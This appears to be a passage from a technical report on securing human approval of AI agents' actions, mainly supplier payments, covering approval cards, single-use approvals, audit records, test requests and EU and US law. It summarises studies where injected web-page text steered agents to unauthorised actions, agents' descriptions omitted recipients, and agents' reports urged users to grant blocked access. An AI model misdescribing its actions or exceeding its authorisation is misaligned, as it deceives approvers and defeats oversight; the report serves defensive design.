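The fixed form also has to be the same in every program that computes the digest. Kodathala and colleagues found that Microsoft's design for binding approvals writes some decimal numbers in its own way. For three of five sample numbers, a checking program in another language would have computed a different digest. This mismatch blocks a valid approval, which is much better than accepting an invalid one.

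An ordinary passkey can't display what it signs, so the manager still depends on the page to show the payment that the digest represents.

### Dynamic linking in European payments

European payments law has an earlier form of effect binding, called dynamic linking. Under *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of a 2018 regulation, the payer must see the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and changing either one invalidates the code. Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) reports that the EU's planned payments regulation also covers strong authentication.

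For a batch of payments, the 2018 rule requires the code to match the total and the list of payees. Read literally, the rule would let someone move money from one listed payee to another without invalidating the code. When the finance manager approves a month's invoices together, the gate should include each amount and account in the digest.

Dynamic linking protects against changes after the payer agrees, but the payer still has to notice a payment that was wrong from the start, and people are poor at this. AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues tested this in *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization in Online Bank Security Systems*. They simulated attacks on a system in which the bank texts the payment details along with a code. The attacks succeeded 21% of the time when they altered five or more digits of the account number, and 61% of the time when they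 altered only one.

A computer detects a one-digit change every time if it has the right number to compare against. The gate can therefore check the account against earlier payments to the same supplier and warn the manager if the account is new. Agent Step-Up has a similar check for first-time recipients.

### Cards that the agent doesn't write

An approval card is the summary the approver sees. In Agent Step-Up, the gateway builds it from the stored action, and the agent can't edit it. The title lists every recipient, and the card shows each value exactly as the gateway will use it. The card also marks normally invisible characters and puts the agent's explanation in a separate box labelled as untrusted.

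Kodathala and colleagues tested the card on 15 language models from nine companies. Some agents already send their approval requests to a model instead of a person, so these models are realistic automatic approvers. The models judged 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that looked slightly suspicious. Each request came in three versions: the agent's description alone, the gateway's card with the agent's explanation, and the card alone.

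The models caught 30% of the harmful requests with only the agent's description and 98% with the card, and every model improved. In one test, a user had asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent's description left out a second recipient. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the description, and one explained that "The action matches the user's request exactly". They all refused it when they saw the card, which listed both recipients.

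The card did worst when the agent openly substituted a plausible value, such as a different but reasonable-looking recipient. The models caught 88% of these substitutions. A wrong but ordinary-looking bank account is probably this kind of error.

The card also led the models to refuse 16% of the harmless requests, when they had refused none after seeing the agent's description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test material, which contained placeholder text instead of real messages and files. In 88 of the 103 refusals, the models objected that the agent was about to send a placeholder. Without those, the rate would have been about 2%. The flaw can't explain the improvement on harmful requests, because the models would have caught 92% of them even if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss.

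The study had no human participants, so its results don't directly measure how often people would catch the same requests. However, some harmful and harmless requests had identical descriptions, so no person could have told them apart by reading more carefully. A card that the gateway writes gives people the missing information, but they still have to use it.

It is less clear whether the agent's explanation should stay on the card. Removing it made almost no difference to the language models. But Kodathala and colleagues also simulated an approver who believes the agent's text whenever it appears. That approver let through 54% of attacks with false descriptions when the card included the explanation, the same share as with no card, and 5% when the explanation was removed. Real approvers probably fall in between, so leaving the explanation out is the safer choice for large payments.

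### How people respond to fuller information

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four displays and made 12 decisions.

| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
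|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact values of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact values, original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People approved fewer unsafe requests as the display became more informative, but they still approved almost a quarter of them with the best display. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, since only 20 people used each display. The volunteers knew far less about the work than a finance manager would, but a manager who sees one bad request a year may be less alert than someone who sees six in twenty minutes.

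Exact values weren't enough, partly because many of the violations depended on earlier steps. In the main example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, and the agent later asks to send that auditor a report. The recipient and file name are correct, but the agent has put the raw invoice data in the file. An accurate card for this action alone would look fine. The fourth display adds a sentence on where the file's contents came from and quotes the user's original restriction.

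The agent can also mislead people before they reach the approval step. *Are You Sure?* (2026) found that many of its 303 participants were susceptible to deception by a compromised agent. It recommends warnings that interrupt people's work and make checking easy.

### A card in the browser's own interface

A browser agent raises a further problem because the web page it is using can influence both the agent and the wording of the buttons. In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) built a browser that reads the payee, amount and destination from the form it is about to submit and shows them in its own interface, which the page can't alter. The most prominent button is Deny. This interface is a trusted display as long as the agent doesn't control the browser.

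When the person approves, the browser records the payee and the amount. It checks them again as the request leaves, and if either has changed, it stops the request and shows a new card. It ignores differences in spacing and capitalization, so harmless formatting changes don't stop the request.

The researchers ran 24 scenarios, 13 of them attacks, with agents based on five openly available language models. With no approval step, 78% of attacks succeeded. An ordinary approval prompt, which took its wording from the page's button, reduced this only to 72%. With the card, no attack succeeded, and agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks, compared with 80% without any approval step.

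Irshad and colleagues simulated the human approvers with simple rules, so the zero is less impressive than it sounds. The simulated approver who saw the card refused everything it marked as high risk. The one who saw the ordinary prompt refused only if the prompt named an alarming action that wasn't part of the task. The experiment therefore shows that the card flagged the attacks in these scenarios and that the ordinary prompt usually gave no sign of them. It didn't test how many real people would read the warning and press Deny.

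The risk marking also uses fairly crude matching. It checks whether the payee and amount appear in the user's instruction, so it can miss a match if the user worded either one differently. If a purchasing agent were told to "pay this month's invoices", every payee and amount would count as unmentioned. The finance manager would see the same warning on every payment and probably start to ignore it.

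### Approvals that expire and work once

An approval that names the right payment can still do harm if the gate accepts it twice or after circumstances have changed. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes a prototype that limits what coding agents can do on a Mac. Each approval covers one agent, one exact request and the particular file or other object that the request would affect. It can be used only once and expires after ten minutes. Before acting, the prototype works out all these details again and compares them with the approval.

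The prototype identifies the object because a name can come to refer to something else. Payments have the same problem. If the finance manager approves a payment "to the supplier's account on file", the approval covers whatever account is on file when the money goes out. The gate should look up the account number first, show it to the manager and include it in the digest.

Commey found and fixed a fault in an earlier version of the prototype, which accepted approvals after the content they covered had changed. In the finished version, two of 74 scripted attacks succeeded, and removing the link to particular objects let two more through. The prototype completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, with eight approval prompts. Commey used a simulated reviewer for that test, so the result doesn't show whether people could keep up with the prompts.

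This limit applies only to the approval, so the $40,000 request can still wait until morning. Once the manager approves it, the gate can pay within seconds, so an approval still unused ten minutes later suggests that something has gone wrong.

Ensuring that an approval works only once is harder than it looks. In five of the approval mechanisms that Kodathala and colleagues audited, an approval worked again after the program returned to an earlier saved state. This could happen by accident if a server crashed just after paying the supplier and restarted from a backup. It could then pay again, and the supplier would receive $80,000 in total. The gate can prevent this by keeping its list of used approvals separate from the saved task, so that restoring the task doesn't restore the approval.

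Some payments recur, and asking about each one adds to the manager's fatigue. Agent Step-Up lets the approver tick "allow similar", which creates a limited standing permission. The recipient and account stay fixed, the amount may vary up to a cap, and the permission expires after a set time or number of uses. This helped a fairly careful simulated approver, who no longer had to spot a changed recipient on a new card. For a careless one, the attack's success rate rose from 30% to 70%, because a single thoughtless tick also approved later payments.

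### Checking the action against the task

Effect binding can't prevent a person from approving an action they never asked for, even when it is described accurately. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that people often do this. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They mostly chose "ask", which only postpones the decision. Of the 148 out-of-task actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 when asked, though some may have decided they wanted the extra action.

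The service that carries out the action can instead compare it with the original task. Hossen, whose browser agents approved access that their users hadn't requested, proposes doing this with an authority envelope gate. The envelope lists the actions that the user's task authorises and is fixed before the agent starts work. For account access, it names the account and the program that may access it. The service rejects any request outside the list, whatever the agent has since read or concluded.

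In 70 test runs with the gate, text on a web page steered the agent towards an action that the task didn't authorise. The agent attempted the action in every run, sometimes more than once, and the gate rejected all 103 requests. When the text on the page was harmless, the agent never attempted the action. In all 73 runs where the task did name the action, the gate allowed it. When the task named one account and the page asked for access to another, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved access to the wrong account in all five runs, and the gate blocked it each time. A list that named only the program would have allowed all five.

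After most of the rejected access requests, the agent's final report still listed approving the access as a next step for the user. A user who followed that advice would give the approval that the gate had stopped the agent from giving. Hossen therefore recommends that the service report its decision directly to the user.

This gate's main limit is that the task must name the action in advance. If a user writes "complete any pending setup tasks", the envelope is empty and the gate rejects legitimate actions along with harmful ones. Hossen's program for reading tasks recognises only two sentence patterns. A version for ordinary language would make mistakes, blocking actions the user wanted or allowing ones they didn't. The service also has to know that an agent is acting and receive the envelope through a channel that the agent's web pages can't influence. Both conditions held in the test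 because Hossen ran the service, but an outside supplier's website would need new arrangements to meet them.

"Pay this month's invoices" has the same problem as "complete any pending setup tasks", because it names no supplier, account or amount. The finance manager could list every payment beforehand, but that would be most of the work the purchasing agent was supposed to save. Companies that issue purchase orders might be able to use those instead, since they record the supplier and the agreed price before the invoice arrives. The gate could reject any invoice for more than its order allows and send the manager only the rest.

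## Records, tests and legal duties

An approval gate can require a fingerprint and check every digit of a bank account number, but an auditor a year later can see only what the gate recorded. If it recorded just one word and a time, the auditor can't tell a person's careful approval from one triggered by a scanner opening the link.

### A weak record and a strong one

The weakest record of the $40,000 payment reads "approved, 14:02:05". The table shows a strong record for a version of the payment that the finance manager actually approved. The details are invented.

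| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Payment 4471, from the purchasing agent |
| What the approver saw | Stored copy of the screen: Halden Paper, account 20417735, 40000.00 USD |
| Digest of those values | 9f3c…a1 |
| Channel | Email with a review link, then confirmation on a phone |
| Sent | 14:02:00 |
| Delivered | 14:02:20, from the mail gateway's log |
| Page visits | 14:02:05, mail gateway's network; 14:45:30, finance manager's laptop |
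| Decision | Approve, 14:47:10, by a separate action |
| Responder | Finance manager |
| How identified | Passkey on a phone that the manager enrolled in person |
| Proof of presence | The phone's signature over the digest and request ID, with the "user verified" flag set |
| Type of approval | Individual decision, not a standing permission or automatic rule |
| Payment | 14:47:12, after the digest matched again |

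The scanner also appears in this record, at 14:02:05, but only as a page visit. Because the gate logs visits separately from decisions, a reader can see that software opened the page and that nothing happened as a result.

The delivery time is easy to leave out. AWS recommends logging when the system notified the reviewer and when the reviewer responded, but those times alone aren't enough to tell whether a scanner or a very quick manager responded. The gate has to get the delivery time from the mail gateway. If an outside approver's company won't share it, the field should read "unknown" instead of repeating the sending time.

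A false approval would satisfy some published logging requirements. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling what agents do, requires a signed receipt for each action. For an approval, the receipt records the approver's identity, the decision and the time. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) quotes a similar requirement from the security organisation OWASP. AWS's tutorial code could fill in all three fields after a scanner opens the approval link, because it copies the approver's address from the setup form. Recording how the system identified the approver would expose the problem.

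### When the log says "viewed"

A log of visits can mislead if it attributes software's visits to people. MMohammad (2024), in *False mail notifications and entries in history*, reported that the signing service Docusign was recording documents as viewed when nobody had clicked the link. Support staff suspected the company's spam filter. MMohammad doubted this at first, but five weeks later concluded that Proofpoint's email security software was opening the links. The false entries recorded only views, not signatures, but users in the thread stopped trusting the history.

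Such an entry can also make an honest person look dishonest. In *Employee Claims to have not received a document*, Claudia35610705jmg4 (2024) asked users of Adobe's software about an employee who denied receiving two documents that the log showed as viewed. The sender guessed that the employee was lying, and a reply insisted that a document marked as viewed "is definitely seen". Nobody in the thread mentioned scanners or established what had happened. "Page opened from this network address" would have been a fairer entry than "viewed".

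### Who writes the record

Even a detailed record is weak evidence if the agent that needed the approval wrote it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves this by comparing a case where a person approves the action with one where nobody does but the agent writes the same log entry. Any rule based only on the log must give the same result in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

The remedy is a second record that the agent doesn't control, such as the log of a gateway every action has to pass through. An auditor should check each entry in the agent's log against the gateway's, which can reveal entries for things that never happened, and each entry in the gateway's log against the agent's, which can reveal actions the agent left out. In one of the paper's examples, the agent's log contains three emails and the gateway's contains four.

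Kainan and Hershman explain that a valid signature shows which system produced a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the contents are true or complete. A signature also can't stop someone deleting the whole record. Bindschaedler and colleagues deal with deletion by keeping approvals in a ledger that accepts new entries but no changes. The program that carries out the action checks the ledger first, so a missing approval blocks the action instead of just leaving a gap for an auditor to find.

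### Reviewing old approvals

Few companies will have records this full for past approvals, but they can often piece together some of the missing fields:

1. Save the logs from the mail gateway, chat program and web server before they expire.
2. Match approvals to payments in both directions, and investigate any that lack a partner.
3. Compare each decision time with the delivery time. An approval that came before delivery almost certainly came from software if email was the only way to see the request.
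4. For each mail gateway, plot how long approvals took. People's answers usually range from minutes to days, so a cluster at a few seconds deserves attention, along with the other signals that phishing simulations use.
5. Search the web server's log for later attempts to answer, such as the finance manager's late click on Reject in the earlier timeline. The approval record won't contain them.
6. Check calendars for approvals given while the approver was on leave or on a flight.
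7. Ask the approver about the doubtful cases, starting with payments the company might still recover. It is better to ask "What do you remember about this payment?" than to begin with "The log says you approved this."
8. Add the finding to the record as "confirmed", "contradicted" or "unknown", and leave the original entry in place.

This review is best at finding scanners and unfurlers, because they answer quickly, and often in groups. An AI agent that works in the manager's own browser during working hours may leave nothing unusual in any log. The manager might not know which approvals were the agent's either, and many of these entries will therefore have to stay "unknown".

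### Test requests that nobody should answer

A company can test a gate by sending requests that should never get an answer:

1. Create requests that look real but can't do any harm. They should use the live gate, the usual sender and the usual email template, with a payment that the last step discards. The Activepieces approvals described earlier worked in test mode and failed only after publication.
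2. Send them through every mail gateway and chat channel that real approvers use, including those at outside companies that agree to take part.
3. Include some real approvers' mailboxes, because a fresh test mailbox has no mail rules, assistants or AI agents. Tell the approvers in person or by phone. An agent that can read "please ignore this test" in the inbox might behave differently.
4. Cover ordinary events. Turn on an out-of-office notice, paste a link into a chat, and report one of the emails as phishing.
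5. Leave each request open for as long as a real one, since some scanners visit hours later.
6. Count any recorded decision as a failure, whether it is Approve or Reject. If a person answered by mistake, note that, but keep the failure in the count until the logs confirm it.
7. Ask a person to answer a few extra requests, to check that the gate would have recorded a decision if one had arrived.

The number of page visits shows how demanding the test was. If scanners opened 90 of 300 pages and the gate recorded no decisions, it handled 90 real visits correctly. If nothing opened any page, even a gate with one-click links would have passed, so the test shows only that no scanner came.

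### What 300 clean trials prove

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. Suppose software answers a fraction *p* of requests, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that *n* trials all come out clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

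*p* ≈ 3/*n*

For 300 clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. A gate that let software answer 1% of requests would pass this test about one time in 20. With that gate, a company that sends 1,000 requests a year would record about ten false decisions annually. To lower the bound to one in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 clean trials.

The formula fails when the trials aren't independent, and trials behind one mail gateway usually aren't. A scanner that never presses buttons won't press one in any of 300 emails, so sending all 300 requests through its gateway gives almost no information about other gateways.

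Suppose the company instead sends 15 requests through each of 20 gateways, and each gateway's scanner either answers every request or answers none. The company has then run 20 trials, not 300, and the bound rises from 1% to about 14%. Real scanners probably fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence. If the test finds no failures, the company can't tell where, because it has no failures to compare. The cautious choice is to count gateways instead of requests.

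A company whose approvers all use one gateway doesn't need to know about other gateways, but it still has to allow for changes over time. One user in the Docusign thread noticed false views only five or six times in six months. Hundreds of emails sent on one afternoon could easily miss a fault like that, so the trials are better spread over several weeks, with varied messages.

Clean results also go out of date. The company should repeat the test when it changes its mail filter, chat program or gate, and when approvers from a new company join. It should also send a few test requests every week to catch unannounced changes. After a known change, the count of clean trials restarts from zero.

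### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. These include AI used for purposes such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in some regulated products. An agent that pays suppliers probably isn't high-risk, but one that screens job applicants could be.

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. It doesn't list approvals among the events that must be recorded. The log must identify the people who verified a result only when the system is used for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd.

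The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

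Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

None of these articles mentions decisions triggered by a scanner or explains how to show that a person made the decision. A false approval in a log still counts as a recorded event under Article 12. Article 14 is harder to satisfy, because a person can't effectively oversee a system if other software answers first.

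Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, explains that to show oversight was possible, a record must show that someone had the authority to intervene and enough time to use it. The finance manager in the earlier timeline had no time at all, and even a perfectly preserved log would hide this if it omitted the delivery time. Janssen has planned an experiment to test whether experts can answer such questions from different kinds of records, but the paper has no results.

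Researchers disagree about how much Article 12 requires. Janssen thinks a basic event log may meet part of the duty. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of system events are not enough when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles or oversight that nobody exercised. Janssen's reading seems closer to the wording of Article 12, which does not require proof that a person exercised oversight.

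Passing the tests described above wouldn't establish compliance with Article 14 either, because they can show that software can answer, but not whether the people who answer are paying attention. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests don't easily cover effective oversight.

These duties don't apply yet. A recent amendment moved the start date for listed uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), left the wording of the three articles unchanged, but it allows the Commission to limit some duties, including those in Articles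 12 and 14, for products that other EU laws already regulate at least as strictly.

### US rules on signatures and electronic agents

The most detailed US rules on electronic approvals apply to records that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires, for example from drug makers. eCFR's *Part 11—Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997) requires a signed record to show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as "review" or "approval". The signature must be linked to its record so that nobody can easily copy it to another.

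An organisation must verify a person's identity before giving them an electronic signature. A signature that does not use biometrics needs at least two components, such as an ID code and a password. Someone who signs several records in one session needs only one component for each signature after the first.

A one-click approval link would fail Part 11's signature rules because anyone who has the link can use it. A scanner couldn't supply the required ID code and password, but an AI agent with the manager's saved password could supply both. The system might accept that signature, even though the rules allow only its owner to use it. Part 11 doesn't mention scanners, but it requires organisations to validate their systems and keep time-stamped audit trails in which changes don't hide earlier entries. Test requests and careful corrections would fit well with those requirements.

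Ordinary business dealings come under a broader and less demanding law, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), which is a model for state laws. Under UETA, almost anything counts as an electronic signature, including a click, if a person used it "with the intent to sign the record". The official comments add that if evidence shows the person lacked that intent, there was no signature.

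A scanner's visit therefore probably isn't the finance manager's signature. A supplier might argue, however, that the scanner was the company's electronic agent and that its click bound the company. Under UETA, electronic agents are programs that act or respond without a person reviewing each step. According to the comments, such a program is a tool, and whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for what it does. The Arizona Legislature's *44-7009. Attribution and effect of electronic record and signature* includes this rule in the statute itself, attributing a record to a person if it was the act of "the person's electronic agent".

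That argument looks weak because, under the comments, a machine's intention comes from how people programmed and used it. The company installed the scanner to inspect links, not to agree to anything. But neither the act nor its comments discuss such scanners, so a court would have to decide.

UETA also lets a person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent sometimes undo the result, if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The comments suggest providing that chance with a confirmation screen. The rule could help an outside approver who tapped Approve just to see the invoice, provided the approver reported the error promptly and hadn't benefited from it. It wouldn't cover a scanner's visit, because no person made the error. The general law of mistake would apply instead.

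UETA also would not determine who bears the loss if the $40,000 went out by bank transfer. It excludes electronic fund transfers covered by a separate part of US commercial law, though it can still apply to the deal with the supplier and to related accounting records.

The law treats an AI agent that answers for the manager differently from a scanner. Under UETA, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed the terms. The drafters foresaw programs that learn and act autonomously, and left courts room to adapt the definition of "electronic agent". If the manager set up an agent to handle suppliers' requests, the agent's approval could well bind the company, even though company policy required the manager to consider the payment personally.
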